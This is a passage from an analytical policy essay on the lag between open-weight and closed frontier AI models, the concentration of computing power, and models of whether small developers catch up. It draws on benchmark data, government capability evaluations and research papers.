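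The 12-point gap in October understated how far behind open-weight models were, because Artificial Analysis counted Kimi as one although its weights were still eight days from release. The best models available to download that day, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32. 杨 notes that this was 26 points behind the leader and below Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 36.

### DeepSeek's widest gap and narrowest gap

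Two of the histories seem to contradict each other about the winter of 2024–25. The gap was widest at DeepSeek-V3 in December according to yaroslavvb, but narrowest around DeepSeek-R1 in January according to the comparison of 17 benchmarks.

Part of the difference is real, because DeepSeek closed some of the gap within a month. OpenAI had been selling its reasoning model o1-preview since September, and DeepSeek had no competing reasoning model until R1.

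But V3's 9.8-month lag probably has more to do with the choice of tests. yaroslavvb scored every model on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, whose tests suit the models of 2026. Older models fail nearly all of them, so their ranking depends heavily on luck. yaroslavvb warns of this for models from 2023, and the problem may well extend into 2024. On these tests, V3 scored level with Claude 3 Opus, which dates from March 2024. On the ECI, V3 scored 132.3, well above Claude 3 Opus at 126.8 and a little below o1-preview at 134.6. If o1-preview was the first closed model to pass V3, the lag was only three and a half months.

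R1's position also depends on which tests are used. Raschka's lag of 130 days is exactly the time between OpenAI's release of o1-preview and the release of R1, so the two models were about level on the Progress Index. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose for that era, R1 was 12.1 points behind, and DeepSeek did not catch up until it released an updated version in May 2025.

A small error in a model's score can change its estimated lag by months because developers release models at irregular intervals. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on the ECI, between GPT-5 (August 2025, 150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025, 153.5). Matching it with Gemini 3 Pro gives a lag of five months. If it had scored two points lower, it would have been matched with GPT-5 instead, giving a lag of more than eight months. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so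 the data don't rule out either lag.

This error tends to make measured lags too long. The first model to pass a given score has often had a lucky result, and testers usually try more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to get one early.

### Different lags for different abilities

A single overall figure also hides large differences between skills. At its launch in July, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that these rivals were then 37 and 7 days old. Taken at face value, such results meant K3 had caught up.

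A week later, the British and American testing institutes published a report on K3's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test gave each model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The most capable models reached the most serious outcome, running code of their choice, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while K3 reached it in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5.

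These results are preliminary, and the institutes tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so they compare the most the models can do, which may be more than an ordinary customer could get from the American ones. They are still a reason not to assume that a lag measured by general tests holds for a particular danger. The lag can also be shorter for a particular danger, as with GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be about six months behind in general but only about four in hacking.

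### Models that nobody outside has tested

All these lags start when a closed model goes on sale, but its developer had the model earlier. Raschka mentions that laboratories may have reached the same scores sooner with private models. Open developers also take time to publish, so the lag between finished models is

lag between releases + the closed developer's delay − the open developer's delay.

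Companies rarely disclose these delays, but Cloutier and colleagues give two examples. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. The researchers assume that Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would mean it released Fable 5, the related model it sold to the public, 114 days later. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind Fable 5, so it would have been up to 289 days, or nine and a half months, behind the finished Mythos. The gap would be smaller if Amazon also took time to release Ergo after training it.

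Cloutier and colleagues use these examples to argue against the suggestion that open models only seem to catch up faster because American companies now spend longer on safety tests. If the delay between training and release has fallen from 218 days to 114, closed models are reaching the market sooner, which would make the measured lag of open models longer. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and one of the dates is a guess.

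Anthropic let CAISI test Mythos Preview while withholding it from the public, allowing a rare comparison between models on general sale and a restricted one. On the same Chrome flaws, Mythos Preview earned 57.2 percent of the available points. Two closed models on sale, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, earned 40.7 and 38.1 percent, and GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 percent. On this test, the best closed models on sale were roughly midway between the best open-weight model and the restricted one. But GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on CAISI's hacking puzzles.

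The right starting date for measuring the lag depends on the question. The release date works for estimating when open-weight models will match an ability the public can already buy. It also matters for distillation, because copiers usually can't collect a model's answers until it is on sale. But judging who is ahead in building AI requires counting models that laboratories have trained but not yet released, and the published lags leave those out.

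### What a few months' lag can and cannot show

The measurements support the fourth premise of the argument that control is lost. On general tests, open-weight models have matched closed models that were about two to ten months old. The longer lags were mostly on private tests. A company that offers a new ability only through a paid service should therefore expect others to release an open-weight model with a comparable ability within about a year, and perhaps much sooner. Defenders can use that time to prepare, but they can't count on having longer.

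A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. scaling01 writes that the length of the software tasks models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model two months behind can handle tasks about 70 percent as long as the leader's, and a model eight months behind only a quarter as long. On Epoch AI's index, the average gap in 2026 was 8 points. When the index began, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in task length. If that relation still holds, closed models could handle tasks about three times as long as open models can.

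The lag is a much weaker guide to who could take the lead. Two companies could each be three months behind for different reasons. The first might do nearly all its own research, slightly more slowly than the leader, while the second needs three months to copy whatever the leader releases. As long as the leader keeps releasing models, release dates and test scores can't be used to distinguish the two. If the leader stopped, the first company would soon pass it and the second would slow down. A short lag also doesn't mean that the follower has nearly as much computing power as the leader, because methods take less computing power once the leader has found them.

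Ranking first would be good evidence that an open-weight model had caught up only if the result held up on tests its developer couldn't prepare for. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on the four tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose for current models, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it and partly because they don't think benchmarks capture real work well. The lead would also have to last, because OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a new model every 51 days on average in the current era, and an open-weight model could be first for a few weeks just because of when it came out.

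The lag also depends on a few companies continuing to release open-weight models. Without K3.1 Pro, the best remaining model on December 3 might have been Ergo, and the lag could have been as long as 177 days. EconoTimes reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, was due in November but may not appear until 2027 because of American limits on access to advanced computing power.

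## What the frontier still needs: computing power

The chip shortage that may delay GLM-5.5 is relevant to the argument that control is lost, because that argument depends on an unstated premise that building more capable models requires nothing governments could withhold. Developers need computing power to experiment with ways of training a model, to train it, and to run it once it is finished. The amounts differ enormously, so someone can download and use Kimi K3 without being able to build its successor.

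Chips vary too much in computing power for a simple count, so analysts convert them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, called H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The figures come from chip specifications, and real performance can be lower.

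### Training runs and the clusters behind them

Developers of closed models rarely disclose how much computing power a training run took, so the size of their data centers serves as a rough guide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that training compute for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Most of that growth came from larger machines, which by 2025 had more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and drew as much power as a medium-sized city.

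By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing power at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The table lists some of the record holders, with two large Chinese sites for comparison.

| Data center | Country | Date | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 (SpaceX) | United States | September 2024 | 100,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | United States | June 2025 | 300,000 |
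| Prometheus (Meta) | United States | May 2026 | 760,000 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | United States | July 2026 | 1.1 million |
| Hyperion (Meta) | United States | January 2028, planned | 3.7 million |
| Zhangbei (Alibaba) | China | January 2026 | 130,000 |
| Horinger (Huawei) | China | November 2026 | 81,000 |

DeepSeek-V3's training took 2.8 million chip-hours, which Colossus 2 could supply in about two and a half hours. Moonshot reportedly trained Kimi K3 on a cluster of 20,000 chips. If those were H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, Colossus 2 has about 55 times the cluster's capacity. The difference between the training runs is probably smaller, because SpaceX shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and nobody has said how much of it any one run uses.

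Even people who want frontier training to be cheap agree that it is expensive. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski argues for a publicly supported research commons that would work in the open. He puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars and accepts that even a well-funded commons could not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories.

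The supply of chips is growing quickly too, but more slowly than it was. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), but the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total must eventually slow to match it. Training runs that kept growing fourfold a year would then take an ever larger share of the world's chips. That can't continue indefinitely, so either the runs will grow more slowly or fewer companies will be able to afford one.

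### Experiments cost more than the final run

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of this paid for the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to basic research, experiments and generating training data.

It was hard to know whether OpenAI's spending was typical until MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller companies, disclosed theirs before their stock-market listings. According to longform.social, Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small part of research spending at these companies too.

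Experiments take so many chips partly because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and the team has to test it at larger scale to find out. A company with more chips can therefore test more ideas and find more ways to save computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, this is one advantage of rich laboratories, but scarcity pushes poorer ones to try risky ideas that might save a great deal of computing power. Poorer laboratories also lose less when such an idea fails, because their training runs are smaller. DeepSeek's compressed form of attention is one result of this pressure.

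High research spending makes leading more expensive than following, because the leader pays for the ideas that fail. Epoch AI, quoted by longform.social, points out that if most of the money goes to exploration, a competitor who learns what worked could reproduce the results for a fraction of the cost. On OpenAI's 2024 figures, that fraction could be as low as a tenth, but only if the competitor made no mistakes and needed no experiments to adapt the method.

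### Running one copy and running a service

Kimi K3's weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, set a minimum for the hardware needed to run it. A common type of AI chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding the weights takes

1,400 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 17.5,

or at least 18 chips. K3 uses only 104 billion weights for any one token, but the next token may need different experts, so all of the weights have to be ready. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Servers usually hold eight chips, so a realistic minimum is three servers with 24 chips, which leaves about 520 gigabytes for everything except the weights.

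AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so buying 24 would cost several hundred thousand dollars or more, but few users need to buy them. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, 24 chips cost $48 an hour, or about $1,150 a day and $420,000 a year. Many companies and universities could afford that, and so could a criminal group that needed the model for only a week. Users willing to let a hosting company see their requests can pay even less, because they share its machines with other customers.

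Serving many people is much harder. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions within two days of launching K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, Liu (2026) reports in *What is China’s Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled*. The company's president, Yutong Zhang, had already said that its inability to simply add computing power "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency" (quoted by Gordon). Efficiency had helped Moonshot build K3, but the company still didn't have enough chips to meet demand.

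Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, says in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that export controls have constrained computing capacity across Chinese laboratories and that "they talk about it all the time". He thinks this makes publishing weights more attractive, because other companies can then host the model on hardware they have already paid for. A developer short of chips can thus reach far more users than its own data centers could serve.

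Those outside hosts relieve only one of Moonshot's shortages, because they run K3 for their own customers and Moonshot can't use their chips for its experiments. Moonshot may also lose useful data, since it doesn't normally see the tasks people give K3 when another company hosts it. Lambert argues in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that training increasingly depends on tasks that people bring to coding agents at work, and that closed laboratories may be able to train directly on users' feedback.

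Agents increase the demand for computing power because they can work around the clock. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 4.3 million a day, which would cost about $65 at K3's price of $15 per million output tokens. Ten thousand such agents would cost about $650,000 a day, or nearly $240 million a year, not counting the text they read. An organization that hosts the model itself might pay less, but it would still need the chips. Even when everyone can download the same model, a laboratory with a large cluster can run far more copies of it.

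This shortage may ease faster than the others. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates how much agent work the world's chips could do, based on their memory and connection speeds as well as their computing power. By this estimate, capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power alone grew 2.6-fold.

### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing power that five leading American developers were using for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025.

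| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceX's AI division | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

OpenAI's computing capacity had grown about 17-fold in two years. In 2025, the company used roughly half of its computing power for research and training and the rest to serve around a billion users. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, about three times as much as the year before. Moonshot raised $2 billion in its May 2026 funding round, one twenty-fifth of that amount. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic, whose costs were lower than OpenAI's, spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of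 about $9.7 billion.

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts the world total at around 20 million, so well over half was used for other things, such as choosing advertisements or serving cloud customers. A new competitor could therefore assemble a very large cluster without waiting for new chips, if the owners of existing chips were willing to rent them out.

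Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone owns about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent almost all the computing power they use from other companies. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or computing power rented abroad.

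China's share is larger when chips are counted by where they end up. Since 2022, the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power and China about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new capacity rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has 18 percent of the chips but 10 percent of the computing power, so the average chip there is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

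Manufacturing is more concentrated still. Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the computing power of all AI chips, and Google and Amazon for most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). AMD and Huawei are the other large suppliers. Google's share is growing quickly. Broadcom, which supplies its chips, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the combined computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. Yet competition among chip designers does little to spread out production, because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. Because of this, Epoch AI could use customs records to estimate where the chips went.

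### Can holders of open weights push the frontier forward?

These figures are the basis of danielms's November 2026 argument. He worries most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do better research. He argues that open-weight models won't start this process because they are not intelligent enough and cannot work long enough without help, and because anyone outside the leading laboratories who tried to use them this way would lack the computing power for the research and training.

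His first reason is temporary. Open-weight models have been matching closed ones within months, so a downloadable model will probably be able to do the research that the laboratories' internal models do now. The argument will then depend on his second reason, computing power. A strong research model can propose many changes to a training method, but testing the promising ones still takes chips, and so does running the model itself.

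The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up this work is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent a small team to Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

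METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate had risen 1.9-fold, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. If the increase can be divided that simply, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without that assistance.

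The estimate is rough. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work. Outsiders can't check the reasoning properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

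METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Chips could still have mattered, because training is only one use of them. If AI assistance caused most of the speedup, Anthropic got it by running models, which also takes computing power. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had over a million H100-equivalents for all its work.

danielms cites the assessment in support of his view that the gap between the laboratories' internal models and open-weight ones is probably widening. METR compared Anthropic mainly with its own past, so the assessment doesn't measure that gap. But it does make a widening gap more plausible. If the frontier advances twice as fast and open-weight models stay four months behind, those four months cover twice as much progress. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the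 next year.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reaches a similar conclusion in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He and others objected when OpenAI planned in 2016 to publish its work, because they expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak and let anyone with a copy become a frontier laboratory. They did not yet know how much computing power training would take. He finds the present situation less frightening, because people who have an open-weight model "can use it but not improve upon it".

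### How much a smaller developer can do

Alexander's remark is wrong if taken literally, because people improve open-weight models all the time. Gordon reports that Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent, Composer 2, and that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its model Inkling. Outsiders with enough chips could also attempt the kind of further training that made K3 so much better at hacking. When the concern is a specific danger, such an improvement may matter more than the model's overall rank.

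Alexander's argument depends on the narrower claim that people who have the weights can't improve a model as fast, or across as many abilities, as a leading laboratory can. Cursor and Thinking Machines don't contradict this, because in neither case did an outsider use downloaded weights to overtake the best closed models overall.

Moonshot is a harder case for the view that reaching the frontier takes vast computing power. Lambert is surprised that the best closed models did not pull further ahead of open ones from the second half of 2025 to mid-2026, given how much more computing power their developers had. He credits the open developers' abundant talent and "sufficient computing power". He also argues that training a model near the frontier costs little compared with deploying it widely, so if the United States banned open models above some size, another country would eventually train and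 publish them. Still, he expects the American closed laboratories to draw clearly ahead. The success of K3 is compatible with that, because although Moonshot came close to the leaders with far fewer chips, we don't know how far it would have got if the leaders had never built their models.

National shares can also mislead, because a competitor needs only one large cluster. China has just over 5 percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, or about a million, which is nearly as many as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. If China gave most of them to a single developer, that developer could operate on Anthropic's scale. In practice, many companies share those chips, and most have other uses for them.

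Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist, with considerable uncertainty, that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024. These chips provide about half a percent of the world's computing power, so they hardly change the balance between the United States and China, but there are five times as many of them as in K3's reported cluster. The official count also misses computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American rules have generally allowed and which Epoch AI's own smuggling estimate leaves out.

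China's own chips are a growing alternative. They already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-weight model on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips. Software is one obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects that developers who can get Western chips will prefer them for at least the next few years. The software problems make training on domestic chips more expensive, but still possible.

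The larger obstacle is quantity. Huawei's Horinger data center cost an estimated $6.4 billion and has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the data center will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, when Meta plans to have 3.7 million at Hyperion. Horinger would then have about 4 percent of the capacity of the largest American site.

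Huawei can't easily catch up by building more chips, because it lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies an AI chip with data. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's supply of usable memory at 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold over the same period. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Even a hundredth of Nvidia's output is a lot for one developer. The world's Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to at least 12 million H100s, and a hundredth of that would be 120,000, six times the cluster that reportedly trained Kimi K3.

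## Whether followers catch up: the arithmetic

A developer with far fewer chips than the leader can train a better model every year, because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. The leader benefits from the same improvements, so whether the smaller developer catches up depends on how fast each one's resources grow and on what counts as catching up.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this progress. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. For example, training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of test photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model each year, for the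 largest spenders as well as the smallest.

They illustrate this with a large company, a mid-sized firm and an individual, each spending a constant amount. A model gains an ability they call Capability X once it passes a certain level of performance. The company gets it first, then the firm, and eventually the individual, but by then the company's models are far past that level.

This simple version assumes that everyone has equal access to better methods and can use only the models they train themselves. The second assumption is false when open-weight models are available, because people who download one get Capability X without training anything.

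### An illustrative case

Suppose cheaper chips and better methods together make each dollar of training four times as effective every year for every developer. Suppose the leader also spends four times as much each year. The leader's effective compute then grows 16-fold (4 × 4) each year. These round numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

A rival has half the leader's effective compute, and its compute grows just as fast. Its lag is

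log(leader's effective compute ÷ rival's) ÷ log(yearly growth) = log 2 ÷ log 16 = 0.25 years,

or three months. The lag stays at three months as long as both keep growing at the same rate.

Another developer starts level with the leader but never increases its budget, so it gets only the shared gain.

| Year | Leader's effective compute | Fixed-budget developer's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 16 | 4 |
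| 2 | 256 | 16 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 6 | 16.8 million | 4,096 |

The fixed-budget developer reaches the leader's year-one level in year two and its year-three level in year six. It eventually matches every level the leader has reached, but it falls further behind each year.

The same formula can convert a lag into a share of compute. If effective compute grows 16-fold a year, the measured lags of two to ten months mean that followers have between about two-thirds and one-tenth of the leader's effective compute. A developer with one fifty-fifth of the leader's effective compute, the ratio between Moonshot's reported cluster and the largest data center, would be about 17 months behind. Kimi K3 was much closer than that, probably in part because the training runs differed less in size than the clusters did.

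### Measured growth rates

The round numbers are close to some current estimates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the cost of training frontier models is growing 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. Total spending on computing power is growing about as fast as training costs, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

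Progress in training methods is much harder to measure. Bengio and colleagues give a range of two- to sixfold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools several estimates, including 2.5-fold for image recognition, 2.7-fold for pre-training language models and 3.2-fold for running open-weight models. If methods improve threefold a year, shared efficiency grows 1.49 × 3 ≈ 4.5-fold and the leader's effective compute grows about 16-fold, almost exactly as in the illustration.

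But the threefold rate could be well off. Epoch AI's best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. That estimate includes post-training, which most earlier estimates leave out or only partly capture. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6-fold a year when the training data and model size stay the same.

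The table uses Epoch AI's figures for chips and spending to show how much this matters. The last column gives the time a developer must wait to reach a given level with a thousandth of the budget the leader needed. That wait is log 1,000 ÷ log(shared efficiency gain), whatever the leader does afterward.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Shared efficiency gain | Fixed budget reaches leader's year-three level | Wait with a thousandth of the budget |
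|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 2.4-fold | Year 7.3 | 8.0 years |
| 3-fold | 4.5-fold | Year 5.5 | 4.6 years |
| 10-fold | 14.9-fold | Year 4.4 | 2.6 years |

So even with fast progress, a small developer that trains its own models waits years. People who download open-weight models have been waiting months.

### Why a growing lead might matter less

A lead that grows in years and in computing power can still shrink in what it buys. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make this argument about "meek" models, those trained on a small budget that doesn't grow. They measure performance by loss, a model's average error in predicting text, which falls with effective compute *C* according to

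*L*(*C*) = 1070 × *C*^−0.155 + 1.7.

The 1.7 is error that no amount of computing removes. The rest shrinks more and more slowly as *C* grows. Let *A* stand for 1070 and *α* for 0.155. If shared efficiency multiplies everyone's effective compute by *s* each year, and the leader's spending grows by a further factor *g*, then after *t* years

loss gap = *A* × (*s*^*t* × *C*₀)^−*α* − *A* × (*s*^*t* × *g*^*t* × *C*₀)^−*α*,

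where *C*₀ is the compute both started with. The gap is zero at first, rises while the leader pulls away, and falls once the leader has little error left to remove. It peaks at

*t* = log[log(*s* × *g*) ÷ log *s*] ÷ (*α* × log *g*).

Gundlach and colleagues set *s* at about 3.9 and *g* at about 3.6, and start both developers with $1,000. With these values, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.09 by year ten and 0.01 by year twenty.

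By year twenty, though, the leader would be spending over $100 trillion on a single training run, roughly what the whole world produces in a year. No company will spend that much, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The team also tried stopping the leader's spending growth after five years, and this made little difference to the gap because more spending was already buying very little by then.

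The argument's weaker point is that loss may not measure what people care about. Only a few words in a large body of text depend on arithmetic, so learning arithmetic may lower a model's loss only slightly. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, and they are also unsure whether their result holds for reinforcement learning or for contests in which a small advantage decides who wins.

Their evidence is mixed too. Models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to run had narrowed the gap with the best models on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam. But when they compared models by size, as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

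### Meek and mighty metrics

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up that shares all three of the earlier authors, work out which measures of performance let small developers catch up. They consider any score *P*(*C*) that changes smoothly with effective compute and never falls as compute grows. Such a metric is meek if, for every starting compute *C*₀ and every pair of yearly growth rates *b* > *a* > 1,

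*P*(*b*^*t* × *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* × *C*₀) → 0 as *t* → ∞.

In other words, the gap eventually vanishes however much faster the leader grows. If it doesn't, the metric is mighty.

They prove that every metric with an upper limit, such as an exam scored from 0 to 100 percent, is meek. The slower developer's compute still grows without limit, so both developers' scores approach the same ceiling and the gap between them shrinks toward zero.

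A metric that has no ceiling and grows regularly enough is meek exactly when *P*(*C*) ÷ log log *C* goes to zero. The growth rates in the illustrative case, 16 for the leader and 4 for the fixed budget, show why log log *C* is the boundary.

- If *P* = log *C*, the gap after *t* years is *t* × log 4, which grows forever.
- If *P* = log log *C*, the gap settles at log(log 16 ÷ log 4) = log 2, or about 0.69. It neither closes nor grows.
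- If *P* grows more slowly still, the gap closes.

Very few useful measures grow as slowly as log log *C*, which would rise by only 0.69 if training compute went from 10²⁵ calculations to 10⁵⁰. In practice, a metric that keeps rising with compute is almost certainly mighty, and the important question is whether it has an upper limit.

The same ability can often be measured against a fixed standard or against competitors. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess programs. A cheap smartphone can now beat any world champion, so anyone who only wants to beat people doesn't need a supercomputer. But a program's strength relative to other programs has no obvious limit, and more computing power keeps raising it.

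### Success rate and task length

Fogelson and colleagues' best example uses one trend to produce both results. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. They assume that the frontier horizon doubles every seven months, and they start both the leader and a fixed-budget developer at GPT-4's level in March 2023. Given the paper's growth rates for chips, methods and spending, the fixed-budget developer follows the same path at about 55 percent of the leader's speed.

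The table applies their formulas to three later dates.

| | March 2028 | March 2033 | March 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's success on four-hour tasks | 87% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Fixed-budget developer's success | 41% | 92% | 99.5% |
| Leader's time horizon | 37 hours | 14,000 hours | 5.4 million hours |
| Fixed-budget developer's time horizon | 2.6 hours | 67 hours | 1,750 hours |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, and nobody knows what a task of five million hours would look like. But they show that whether followers catch up depends on the measure. By 2038, someone who needs four-hour jobs done will barely notice the difference between the two models, even though the leader's will be about 3,000 times better when measured by the longest project it can handle.

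Even on the four-hour tasks, the answer changes if reliability matters more than the average score. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. At the illustrative growth rates, the leader would halve its errors every 1.6 years and the fixed-budget developer every 3.2 years. The ratio of their error rates would keep growing even as the difference in percentage points disappeared. The ratio matters to anyone who runs a model a million times a day and has to fix each failure.

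### What reaches small developers, and what stays with the leader

For a threshold capability, a model far above the threshold is little more dangerous than one just above it. Fogelson and colleagues conclude from this that many small developers may eventually train models that pass the same threshold, even if only the frontier companies can do so today.

Even if nobody ever publishes, leaks or steals a model with a given ability, a developer with a thousandth of the leader's budget can train its own about 4.6 years after the leader, on the middle estimate in the table of waits. Stopping open releases would therefore lengthen the wait from months to years, but not make it permanent.

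A ceiling on training compute has the same problem. Suppose governments banned training runs above some size, and a dangerous ability needed 100 times as much compute as the ban allowed. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a permitted run could reach the ability in 4.2 years. At tenfold a year, it would take two. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would therefore have to keep lowering the limit and also restrict research into better methods. He thinks control through chips would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a model with the dangerous ability.

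Delay still has value because it gives governments and companies time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread the "critical period."

Other advantages have no upper limit and can stay with whoever has the most computing power. With more computing power, attackers can hit more targets, work faster and adapt more quickly to defenders, while defenders can search more software for flaws. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use this advantage to protect everyone else, but warn that it may not help in biology, where even a much better model might not find a cure for a disease that a weaker one helped create.

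Rank can matter more than the size of the lead. In trading or litigation, a slightly better model may take most of the winnings. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) provides some evidence from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of text. A frontier model's share of revenue there halves within twelve weeks of its launch period, and about four-fifths of the lost share goes to newer models from other companies.

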